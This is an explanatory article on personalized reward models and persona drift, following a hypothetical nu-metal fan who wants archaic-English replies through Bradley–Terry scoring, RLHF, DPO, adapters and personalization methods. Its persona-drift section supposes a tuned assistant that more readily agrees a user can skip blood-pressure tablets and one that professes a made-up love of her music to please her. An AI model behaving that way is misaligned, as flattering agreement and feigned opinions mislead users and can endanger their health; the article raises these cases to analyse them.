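# Personalized Reward Models for Minority Tastes and the Risk of Persona Drift

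## What are personalized reward models and persona drift?

A personalized reward model scores an AI assistant's answers by how much a particular user or small community is likely to prefer them. Developers use these scores to train or steer assistants for people whose tastes differ from the majority's. Persona drift is an unintended change in an assistant's general character, for instance in how honest or flattering it is, caused by adapting it for a narrower purpose. The practical question is whether tuning an assistant to an unusual taste also changes its character.

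Suppose a user named Ruth runs a newsletter about nu metal, a turn-of-the-millennium mix of heavy metal and hip-hop that many critics disliked. She writes it in mock-seventeenth-century English. She wants an assistant to give short, blunt replies with plenty of "thou" and "hath", and to write about albums in a way that praises them. This is a minority taste, meaning a preference that most other users in the data do not share. Her taste is harmless, but an ordinary assistant will tend to slide back into polite modern prose and balanced reviews because of how developers train assistants.

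### From predicting text to scoring answers

Training starts with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by training the model to predict the tokens in example answers to questions, so that it learns to imitate those answers.

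A developer could stop there with Ruth and fine-tune a model on her back issues. But SFT needs someone to write good answers in advance, and people often can't describe what they like. They can usually say which of two answers they prefer, so the next stage collects preference pairs, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Lambert gives the example of two replies to someone panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests a single run-through. Neither reply is wrong. Ruth would pick the first, though she would want it to use "thou".

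A reward model turns picks like these into numbers. Developers usually build it from a language model, adding a small layer that outputs a single score r for a prompt and an answer together. What connects scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p, and A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to the power r turns this into

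P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two answers have equal scores, people should choose each about half the time. If one scores 2 points higher, people should choose it about 88% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

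### Adding the user to the formula

The formula above uses the same r for everyone. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers usually pool annotators' choices by majority vote or a similar rule before training, which discards the record of who chose what. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) illustrates the consequence with two users, one who prefers formal answers and one who prefers casual ones. A shared reward model averages their preferences, gives both styles about the same score, and satisfies neither user. Ruth is worse off than these two because her tastes account for less than half of the data.

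Personalization changes r(x, y), the score of answer y to prompt x, into r(x, y, u), where u is the user. The Bradley–Terry formula stays the same, but the gap between two answers' scores can now differ from person to person. Suppose the blunt archaic reply scores 0 for a typical user and the warm modern one scores 2. The typical user then picks the archaic reply about 12% of the time. If the same two replies score 3 and 1 when u is Ruth, she picks the archaic one about 88% of the time. The same model can represent both preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) expresses the same idea with a separate reward function for each type of person. Estimating Ruth's scores is hard because she has made only a few choices. Approaches range from one reward model per user to a single model that infers a user's taste from examples.

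A reward model scores answers but doesn't write them, so its errors affect Ruth only when someone uses the scores. There are two common ways to do that. The simpler is best-of-N sampling, in which the assistant drafts several answers and the system delivers the one with the highest score for Ruth. This doesn't change the assistant's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), though a bad reward model will still pick bad answers. The other way is to train the assistant on the scores, which makes persona drift in the weights possible.

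### Training on the scores, and the pull back to the start

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the assistant generate answers, scores them with the reward model, and shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left to itself this goes wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation of what people want and a strong optimizer will find its mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the training maximizes

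average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model).

KL here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over answers the new model produces, of the logarithm of the new model's probability for the answer divided by the starting model's. It is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point, so a smaller β lets the model move further away to increase reward.

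Lambert also derives the ideal solution to this problem, and it is instructive for minority tastes. The best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × e^(r/β).

So training reweights the answers the starting model could already give. As an invented example, suppose the starting model is 1,000 times more likely to write a modern album review than an archaic one, and Ruth's reward model scores the archaic review 2 points higher. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the archaic review's relative odds by e⁴, about 55, so the modern one is still 18 times more likely. With β at 0.2, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the archaic review becomes 22 times more likely. When a taste calls for answers that the starting model rarely gives, a developer therefore needs either a bigger reward gap or a lower β, which weakens the pull toward the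 starting model and leaves more room for other behavior to change too.

The penalty also doesn't distinguish between changes the developer wanted and changes they didn't. It applies to shifts in the probabilities of answers, so it penalizes a shift toward "hath" as well as a shift toward flattery. It also covers only the prompts used in training. If all of Ruth's prompts are about records, the penalty does not directly constrain how the model answers a question about her taxes.

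Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It rearranges the ideal solution to express the reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the new model and its probability under the starting one. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that a developer can compute from the preference pairs alone. Training then widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers, relative to the starting model. Ruth's pairs can therefore go straight into the assistant's training.

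### Adapters

Storing a full copy of a large model for every user would be very expensive. Developers usually train an adapter instead, a small set of added weights, and keep the original model fixed. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) describes the most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A layer of the model multiplies its input x by a big matrix W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer's output becomes W₀x + BAx. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8 (the shorter dimension of the thin matrices), B and A together hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many.

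*Small Is Enough* (2026) describes a system of this type that rewrites AI-edited text in one person's style. It trains an adapter on pairs of machine-styled and user-written passages, counts errors only on the words the user wrote, and stores only the adapter for that user. Ruth's could work similarly, with the system loading her adapter when she logs in and another user's when she leaves.

### Persona, and two kinds of drift

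A persona here means a consistent pattern of behaviour across topics, such as being honest, flattering or reckless. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) note that researchers use the word often and vaguely. They define it as the set of traits, values and style that persists across everything one speaker writes. A person can write formally at work and casually with friends and still have a single persona, they add, as long as the values stay consistent and the situation explains the difference. By that standard, an assistant that writes "thou" to Ruth and "you" to everyone else may still have the same persona, but its persona would have changed if it also became readier to tell her that her plans are sound.

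*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one way to think about why training on a personalized reward might cause persona drift. In this account, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. An answer in blunt archaic English, for example, fits both a character who is accommodating a user's taste and one who also holds seventeenth-century opinions on medicine.

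The phrase "persona drift" has two meanings in the literature. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses it when a model departs from its usual character during a conversation, and *ContextEcho* (2026) uses it for the same change during long coding sessions. The model's weights don't change in these cases, and a new conversation starts without the accumulated transcript. *Objective Matters* (2026) uses the phrase for changes that fine-tuning causes. These changes are stored in the weights, so they appear in every new conversation until someone removes or retrains those weights. Tuning an adapter to Ruth could cause this second kind of drift.

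Measuring persona drift requires some care about prompts. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) separates the behaviour a model expresses from the instruction that asks for it, and defines a trait's expression as the average score of the model's replies given its weights, the instruction and the situation. Flattery from a model told to play a flatterer reveals little about drift. Comparing the original and tuned models under the same ordinary instruction, which doesn't ask for flattery, reveals more.

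### Local to the taste, local to the user

Suppose the tuning works as intended, and Ruth's album write-ups come out blunt, archaic and admiring. The following week she asks whether she can skip her blood-pressure tablets for a few days, and the assistant agrees more readily than it would have before. This is spillover, a change in an untrained trait within the same adapted model. Its most alarming form is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow dataset leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated questions. Now suppose a stranger asks for something to listen to on a train and gets a recommendation for nu metal because Ruth's ratings went into a model they both use. This is cross-user leakage, in which one user's or group's feedback changes what other users get.

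It is not always obvious which changes are intended and which are spillover. If the answer about the tablets is in archaic English, Ruth may find it delightful or maddening, and a developer would have to ask her which. The answer's medical accuracy, however, does not depend on her taste.

A "local" change can therefore mean one that leaves the assistant's other traits alone or one that leaves other people's assistants alone. A safeguard may ensure one without the other. A private adapter keeps Ruth's tuning away from strangers, as long as the system never loads it for them or reuses what it learned. But the term BAx applies to every input x, whether it concerns music or medicine, so privacy alone doesn't confine the change to her taste. Conversely, a developer could train a shared model so carefully that only its prose style changed, with its honesty and judgment intact, but the model would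 then use "thou" with every user.

Many designs fall between a private adapter and a shared model. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) describes one called Per-Pcs, which trains adapters for selected users, cuts them into reusable pieces, and assembles the pieces into adapters for other people. This requires less training, but a piece shaped by Ruth's taste could end up in a stranger's adapter.

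### Serving a taste and professing it

If Ruth asks for a glowing write-up of an album, the assistant can serve her taste by writing one. If it tells her that nu metal is its own favourite music, it is professing to share that taste. *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, makes nearly the same distinction. It applies honesty norms to sincere assertions, which are first-person claims that something is true. It exempts performative assertions, which both sides know are not a direct expression of the speaker's views, such as a persuasive essay written on request. It rules out white lies, such as telling someone that you love a gift you actually dislike. The album write-up is therefore permitted, but a made-up love of nu metal, professed to please Ruth, looks a lot like the lie about the gift.

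The distinction between serving a taste and professing one matters for drift as well as for honesty. In Marks and colleagues' account, behaviour that the user explicitly requested is weaker evidence about the Assistant's own character, because the request already explains it. Praise for nu metal written for a newsletter suggests an assistant that does what the customer asks. But if the assistant gives the same praise without being told to, when asked what it enjoys, that suggests a character who enjoys nu metal and has the other traits such characters tend to have in the pretraining text. An experiment on a model trained to profess a taste is therefore only indirect evidence about an assistant that serves one.

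Preference pairs make the two hard to tell apart. If Ruth keeps picking drafts that open with a declaration of love for the band, perhaps only because the rest of the draft is better written, her reward model may well learn to score such declarations higher. She would then get more of them without having asked.

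## Why does a single reward model fail people with minority tastes?

Suppose an assistant can write album reviews in only two styles, modern and archaic. Ninety percent of users always pick the modern one, Ruth and the other 10% always pick the archaic one, and a developer pools everyone's choices to train one reward model. All that training can adjust here is the gap between the two scores. The recorded choices are most probable when sigmoid(gap) = 0.9, so

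r(modern) − r(archaic) = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2.

The gap of 2.2 is the right fit to the data, and more choices from the same users would only make the estimate more precise. The minority's choices do affect the gap, which would otherwise keep growing for as long as training went on. But a best-of-N system with a draft in each style delivers the one that scores higher, which is always the modern one, so Ruth never gets her style.

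With RLHF, the KL penalty keeps the assistant from always writing in the majority's style. Training multiplies the odds of a modern review by e^(2.2/β), or about 9^(1/β). If the starting model is equally likely to write in either style, a β of 1 gives odds of 9 to 1, so the assistant writes modern reviews 90% of the time. With β at 0.5, the odds are 81 to 1, or about 98.8%. Lowering β helps the majority because the scores are pooled, though it would help Ruth if the scores were her own.

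In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this. A pooled reward model fits best when its choice probabilities equal the groups' average, weighted by each group's share of the data. The minimum possible error for a group grows as its taste becomes more distinctive and as its share shrinks. They also used GPT-4 to simulate users from two groups with different preferences and trained a single reward model on the mixture. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted 70% of one group's choices correctly. This fell to 49% when the other group outnumbered it two to one, and to 42%, worse than chance, at ten to one. Accuracy for the other group rose from 67% to 72%.

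Ruth could ask for archaic English in her prompt, but a reward model can still penalize responses that use it. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, which looks at people who want deliberately ugly or unsettling pictures. In one example, the prompt asked for a blurry, distorted, badly lit image of a tall building. HPSv3, an image reward model that takes the prompt as input, scored the picture that matched the request at 0.17 and a conventionally attractive one at 11.56. An image generator trained on such scores learns to make conventionally attractive pictures even when the prompt asks for something else.

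### What training does when users differ in kind

Pooling also loses most of the information about how strongly people feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) models a population as several types of user, each with its own reward function. In this setting, DPO with enough data ranks answers by Borda count, which is the probability that a randomly chosen user prefers an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. A very strong preference adds little more to this count than a fairly strong one, because the probability that a user picks an answer can't exceed 100%.

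In their starkest example, 90% of users score one answer at 0.5 and a second at 1. The other 10% also score the first at 0.5 but find the second offensive and score it at −10. The first answer has the higher average reward, 0.5 compared with −0.1. But the majority picks the second about 62% of the time, so it wins 56% of all comparisons, and DPO prefers it.

In a second example, some people want long summaries, some want short ones, and some mildly prefer a medium length. Borda count favours medium summaries, which nobody feels strongly about, but only by about 50.3% to 49.7% in each head-to-head comparison.

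Borda count also depends on which alternatives people saw, and collecting more data doesn't solve this. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys and found that changing the mix of alternatives could reorder the answers in 306 of them and could change the top answer in 136.

Some methods estimate the population's average preferences more accurately. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes a different way of fitting rewards that cut disagreement with population-level preferences from 12% to 8% in a test on simulated copies of real users. That would help people whose strong feelings ordinary training underweights. It would do less for Ruth, because most people don't want "thou" and even a perfect average would reflect that.

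### What makes a taste learnable

To serve Ruth separately, a developer has to know which choices are hers. A 90/10 split could mean that 10% of users prefer the archaic style, or that everyone has the same taste and picks the archaic review one time in ten, out of curiosity or inattention. A developer can't tell these explanations apart from one anonymous choice per person. If each person chooses twice, 10% will pick the archaic review both times under the first explanation, but only 1% will under the second.

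Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons can't reveal which answers have the highest average reward, but linking pairs of choices by the same person is enough for an approximate correction to DPO. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes related work showing that two-way choices can mix up the signals from different subpopulations, which is a reason to collect three-way choices or other richer feedback. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) takes up a more basic problem, which is that someone who has to choose between two answers they like equally will appear to prefer one.

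Ruth must also be reasonably consistent. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulated 60 raters in three groups that wanted concise, detailed or technical answers, and made them follow their group's taste 80–85% of the time. At that level, a few choices can reveal a lot about a user's taste. Suppose Ruth picks the archaic draft 85% of the time and a typical user picks it 15% of the time. Each archaic pick multiplies the odds that the chooser shares Ruth's taste by 5.7, so three in a row multiply them by about 180. If the figures were 55% and 45%, the system would need about 60 times as many choices for the same confidence.

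Those choices are hard to collect. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that a platform with many comparisons may still have few from any one user, and that one user's data may not help with another's. Most personalization methods therefore assume that everyone's tastes depend on the same features. Each answer has a list of feature values, φ, which is the same for all users, and each user has a list of weights, λ. The user's reward for an answer is found by multiplying each feature value by its weight and adding the results. Ruth might put a large weight on archaism and a moderate one on bluntness.

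Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, works out how much users must differ for this to succeed. Together, their weights must cover every direction in the feature space that could change which answer is best for someone. If nobody in the data cares about archaism either way, for example, the model could get that feature badly wrong and still predict every choice correctly. When the condition holds, a simple learner's total regret (the reward it loses by not always giving each user their best answer) stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. Otherwise, the regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

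Disagreement between users therefore helps a personalized reward model, although it ruins a pooled one. But Kang's measure weights users by how often they appear, so a direction that only Ruth cares about adds little to it, and the fixed limit on regret could be large. The proof also assumes a clear gap between each user's best and second-best answers. Kang's only tests were simulations with 10 to 100 artificial users.

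### How much real users disagree

Two large datasets record which person made each choice. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. Each was asked to fill in a survey and then talk to language models, mostly about personal values or controversial subjects. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". This produced 8,011 conversations, each linked to a profile of the participant.

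The participants largely agreed that qualities such as factuality and fluency matter, rating their importance at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with a fairly narrow spread. They disagreed more about whether a model should reflect their own values, which averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26. What they said they wanted in the survey also correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain this. Whatever the cause, the weak correlation is a reason not to build Ruth's reward model from a questionnaire alone.

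Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found a problem at an earlier stage, in the answers that language models generate. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers that leaned secular or traditional, or that put self-expression or security first. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers leaned secular and toward self-expression, which matched only 41% of the participants' preferences. Four answers sampled from one model in the ordinary way included a traditional one only 15% of the time.

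If every draft is modern, Ruth's pick can't show whether she likes archaic ones. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by asking a model for four answers at once that represent diverse values, which raised the figure for traditional answers from 15% to 60%. To test whether this helps training, they had GPT-4o pick whichever answer better fitted a given value, then fine-tuned Llama models on its picks. With PRISM's original answers, the tuned models expressed the value better than the untuned ones about half the time, which is no better than chance. With the more varied answers, they did so about 70–90% of the time. Because GPT-4o also judged the results, the experiment shows that models can learn a perfectly steady taste from varied answers, but real people's tastes are less steady.

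Community Alignment, a dataset built with the same method, contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. The median participant made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same answers. They can't do this with PRISM because each of its prompts has only one annotator. Both datasets focus on broad differences in values and contain less evidence about tastes as narrow as Ruth's.

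### Serving a minority without a model for each person

Personal tuning is one of several ways to serve people who disagree. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton pluralistic model, named after the Overton window (the range of opinions a public considers acceptable), gives all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model adopts a particular perspective on request. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a given population would.

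Showing several views suits a question such as whether nu metal was any good. Ruth and the critics' readers would all see her opinion next to the critics'. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports training a single small model to do this, whereas earlier work combined the outputs of several community-specific models. A very unusual taste may still be left out, because Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is some evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". The method also doesn't help with style, because Ruth can't publish a review written in two styles at once.

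Steering gives a user the style she wants. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalization as a form of steering toward the user's own values. Someone has to decide which perspectives are allowed, and if the categories are too broad, the model may stereotype the group.

Although matching the population sounds fair to minorities, in the example at the start it gives Ruth an archaic review only one time in ten, and gives one just as often to everyone who dislikes them. This form of pluralism is better suited to simulating a survey than to writing for a particular person. Ordinary preference training also tends to make models match the population less closely. Sorensen and colleagues found that in most of the models they tested, which were of the LLaMA 2 generation, answers to opinion questions were further from the public's after this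 training than before it.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose MaxMin-RLHF, which optimizes directly for the worst-off group. It sorts users into groups by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices and retraining each reward model on its members. It then trains one assistant, updating it at every step to raise the reward of whichever group is currently doing worst. Formally, it maximizes the minimum over groups of (average reward − β × KL).

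The table applies these rules to the two-style example. It treats a user's reward as the chance of getting the style they prefer and omits the KL penalty.

| Rule | The 90% get their style | The 10% get theirs | Average user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the higher pooled score | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Match the population's spread | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Raise the worst-off group | 50% | 50% | 50% |
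| Steer to each user's known style | 100% | 100% | 100% |

MaxMin-RLHF does badly here because a review can't be in both styles, but it works much better when one answer can please both groups. Chakraborty and colleagues tried it with a majority that wanted positive film reviews and a minority that wanted short ones, and the assistant learned to write short, positive reviews. In a larger test with simulated users, GPT-4 preferred the resulting assistant's answers to the original model's 57.5% of the time on one group's criteria and 60% on the other's. For an assistant trained on a single reward learned from ten-to-one data, the rates were 55% on the majority's criteria and 45% on the minority's.

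One objection to this method is that it has to learn the minority's reward before it can protect the minority, and *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) found that the method's answers served the minority worse as the minority's share of the data shrank. Shirali and colleagues raise another objection, that "worst off" has no fixed meaning here. Adding 10 to all of Ruth's scores changes none of her predicted choices, but it can stop her from being the worst-off user. A developer could measure everyone's reward from a common baseline, such as the starting model's average, but the choice of baseline then determines whom the method helps. Shirali and colleagues favour the average reward for this reason, though they accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

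### One person, one community or everyone

The strongest argument for personal tuning is that Ruth and a stranger don't have to be given the same answer. Most of the difficulties above come from choosing one behaviour for people who want different things, and an album review doesn't require that choice. Guo and colleagues add that a creative tool acts as an extension of its user, so a general preference is at most a sensible default.

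Other questions, such as Ruth's about her blood-pressure tablets, need a shared answer. Shirali and colleagues give two reasons for wanting a single model. The user's type may be unknown, and a widely accepted standard of truth or safety sometimes matters more than individual preference. How far personalization should reach in general is a separate question.

Personalized reward models are useful even to a developer who wants one shared assistant. Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types of user, any DPO-like method that reliably finds the best average must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. Their practical alternative is to train a reward model for each type, average the scores, and use the result to relabel the data for ordinary DPO. This preserves the disagreements but requires training and storing more models.

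Training a reward model for each group of similar users is a compromise between one model for everybody and one for each person, and it gives a niche community more data to learn from. If 200 nu metal fans make 20 choices each, a community model has 4,000 examples, while a personal model for one fan has 20. There is little evidence from real people, however. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, split 21 annotators of Reddit summaries into two clusters and trained a reward model for each. The cluster models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, against 52.1% for one model trained on everybody. All three are close to chance, and the differences are too small to interpret without error bars, which the paper doesn't give. Chakraborty and colleagues' method sorted every user into the right group within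 four rounds, but GPT-4 simulated those users from written descriptions of their tastes, which makes them far easier to sort than real people.

Individual tuning does not have a clearly better record. Kang calls it mixed, citing studies in which personalized methods beat shared ones and another in which shared ones often did as well or better. A community model seems better when members agree about what is being judged and each has given little feedback, but that agreement usually covers only part of anyone's taste. Nu metal fans could together teach a reward model to value a generous review of an unfashionable album, but few of them want the review written in seventeenth-century English, so the model would have to learn the "thou" from Ruth's own choices.

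## How does a reward model learn one person's taste?

To score drafts for Ruth, a system needs a record of her taste and a way to use it in scoring. Designs differ mainly in what they store about her and how much training each new user requires. Most learn from her choices between pairs of answers. They minimize the same Bradley–Terry loss as a pooled model, but with a reward r that depends on the user.

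### Storing a model or a code for each user

The simplest design copies a general reward model and trains the copy on Ruth's comparisons alone, averaging the loss over them. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found this approach 6 to 10 times slower than their own method, partly because they repeated the training for every prediction. A service could keep the tuned copy instead, but a model with a billion parameters takes up about 2 gigabytes, far more than an adapter would.

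Overfitting is harder to avoid. If Ruth has made 20 choices, the model has only 20 yes-or-no answers to learn from, and a model with a billion adjustable numbers can reproduce those in many ways without learning her taste. If the archaic drafts she picked were also shorter, a model trained only on her choices could learn to reward short answers, whatever their style.

A second design shares one reward model among all users and stores only a short list of numbers, called an embedding, for each of them. P-RLHF, a method from 2024, feeds the user's embedding into the model together with the text and trains the embeddings and the shared weights at the same time. Its loss for one comparison has two parts:

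−a × log sigmoid(r(chosen, u) − r(rejected, u)) − (1 − a) × log sigmoid(r(chosen, u₀) − r(rejected, u₀)).

The first part scores the answers for the actual user, u. The second scores them for a generic user, u₀, as if nobody knew who had made the choice. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. The generic part gives the system a sensible default for users it doesn't know, but it is a pooled reward, so it favours the majority. Ruth's choices enter both parts, so they also slightly change the default for everyone else. She gets that default herself until the developer has trained an embedding for her.

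### Inferring the code from a few comparisons

Variational preference learning (VPL), also from 2024, removes the need to train anything when a new user arrives. It adds a second network, an encoder, that reads a user's comparisons and outputs a code z. The reward model then computes r(x, y, z). Because a few comparisons leave room for doubt, the encoder outputs a normal distribution over possible codes, with a mean and a variance for each number in the code. Training maximizes

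average log-probability of the user's choices − β × KL(the user's distribution ‖ a standard normal distribution).

The KL penalty resembles the one in RLHF but applies to codes instead of answers. It discourages the encoder from giving each user an elaborate code that fits a few choices perfectly but doesn't predict any others.

The penalty can also cause posterior collapse, in which training settles on a code that carries no information. This can happen because the penalty falls to zero if every user gets the same standard distribution, and the reward model can already predict many choices from the text of the answers. In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found this failure in VPL. On a dataset with four simulated types of user, none of the numbers in the code varied meaningfully between users at any penalty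 strength they tried. The system still accepted Ruth-style comparisons as input, but it behaved like a single pooled reward model, which a developer who checked only the average accuracy might not notice.

Kim and Kim's remedy uses an imaginary opposite. For each user, they swap the chosen and rejected answers in every comparison, which creates a person with reversed tastes. A collapsed encoder gives both people the same code. Their method adds a loss that pushes the two means to point in opposite directions while keeping the variances alike:

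½ × (1 + cos(mean, swapped mean)) + η × ½ × (1 − cos(log-variance, swapped log-variance)).

The cosine is −1 for opposite directions and 1 for identical ones, so the loss is zero when the means point in opposite directions and the variances match. η sets how much the variances count. Further layers then reshape the distribution so it can represent several distinct clusters of users. On the four-type dataset, this method reached 62.2% accuracy, compared with 57.1% for VPL and 57.4% for a pooled model. Reversing a quarter of the choices to imitate careless users barely lowered its accuracy.

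The code has 1,024 numbers, or about 2 kilobytes at two bytes each. The encoder computes it from at most eight comparisons. With two to four comparisons, a smaller version scored 58.1%, compared with 56.9% for the pooled model.

### Putting weights on shared features

The weighted-sum design is easier to follow by hand. It is the one that Kang analysed, with shared features φ and a separate list of preference weights, w_u, for each user:

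r(x, y, u) = w_u · φ(x, y).

Suppose drafts have two features, archaism and bluntness, each either 0 or 1. The system already serves Omar, whose weights are −2 and −1, and Hanna, whose weights are 0 and 1. An archaic, blunt draft scores −3 for Omar and 1 for Hanna. A modern, gentle draft scores 0 for both, so Omar gets the modern draft and Hanna gets the archaic one. Ruth is new, so the system starts her with the average of their weights, which is −1 for archaism and 0 for bluntness. It therefore predicts that she would pick the archaic, blunt draft over the modern, gentle one only 27% of the time.

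Each comparison she makes moves her weights one step down the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss:

new w = old w + α × (1 − p) × (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)).

Here p is the probability that the system gave to her choice beforehand, so a surprising choice moves the weights further. With the step size α at 1, three comparisons have this effect:

| Ruth picks | over | p before the step | Weights after the step (archaism, bluntness) |
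|---|---|---|---|
| archaic, blunt | modern, gentle | 27% | −0.27, 0.73 |
| archaic, gentle | modern, blunt | 27% | 0.46, 0.00 |
| archaic, blunt | archaic, gentle | 50% | 0.46, 0.50 |

The system now predicts that she would pick the archaic, blunt draft over the modern, gentle one 72% of the time. The choice of pairs matters a lot. The first comparison raises both weights equally because the winning draft had more of both qualities. Showing her similar pairs again would keep raising the weights together without revealing which quality she cares about. The second comparison separates the weights by making her choose between the two qualities.

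This design stores one number per feature for each user, but it can represent only tastes that the features cover. If no feature in φ responds to "thou", no setting of Ruth's weights will make the system score it higher.

A single choice also reveals little about how strong a preference is. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proves that a simplified one-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, can misjudge some new users however many of their choices it is given. It learns a fixed linear rule for turning choices into weights, while the true relationship is curved. This limit is specific to that architecture, since repeated gradient steps can recover the weights from enough varied comparisons. The paper proposes also recording how long people take to choose, because they tend to decide faster when they feel strongly. In a test on 42 people choosing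 between foods, this raised accuracy for people held out of training from 63.1% to 70.5% when the model had 16 of their choices. With four choices, accuracy rose only from 58.1% to 60.5%. Timing might be less useful for album reviews, because it would also depend on how long the drafts take to read.

### Learning where to start

In the example, Ruth's weights started at the average of two people's weights, which happened to be a poor guess. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), which learns the starting weights and the features together so that one gradient step works well for as many people as possible.

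Training repeats two loops. The inner loop takes 10% of a user's training comparisons and moves that user's weights one step from the shared start, w₀, much as in the table. The outer loop then tests the moved weights on the other 90% and adjusts w₀ and the features to reduce the remaining errors. When Ruth joins, the system runs only the inner loop, using the comparisons she has made.

Cai and colleagues also try to stop the outer loop from favoring typical users over unusual ones. They multiply each user's loss by sigmoid((loss − τ) / γ), where τ is the threshold between the harder and easier halves of the users and γ controls how sharply the emphasis changes. A user like Ruth would probably have a high loss at first and so get more weight. In their ablation tests, however, this weighting raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new users only from 37.2% to 37.9%. Learning the starting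 weights helped more, adding nearly two points both overall and for that group.

The finished system uses two features, so it stores two numbers per user. Doubling both numbers never changes which of two answers scores higher, so Ruth's rankings depend only on the angle that her two numbers define. Cai and colleagues tried more features and found almost no improvement. Perhaps the people in their data differ in only a few ways, or perhaps a handful of comparisons can't reveal the other differences. In either case, the system may rank answers poorly for someone whose taste is unusual in a way that the two features miss.

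### Adapting at the moment of use

Another option, called in-context learning, is to put Ruth's past comparisons in the reward model's input, labeled with the answers she chose, so that the model can infer the pattern. This method stores only text and requires no training for new users.

Wang and colleagues tested whether such models actually use the labels. They swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in users' histories, keeping only cases in which the altered history implied the opposite preference on a new pair of answers. A model that had learned the user's taste should have reversed its prediction, but only 14% of the initially correct predictions changed. On one dataset, including the histories still raised accuracy on the training examples from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new examples was only 53%. The researchers suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions appeared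 in a history. Telling one model to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help.

Their own method, preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), writes the comparisons into a small part of the reward model's weights just before scoring. The model reads both answers in a comparison, and the system records a list of internal activations, k, at the end of each. It then updates one weight matrix W in every sixth layer:

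new W = old W + η × v × (k(chosen) − k(rejected))ᵀ.

The vector v comes from the layer that outputs the score, and η is the step size. The update raises the scores of answers whose activations resemble those of Ruth's chosen drafts and lowers the scores of answers that resemble her rejected drafts. The developer trains the shared weights in advance, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so that the model predicts users' other choices well after these quick updates.

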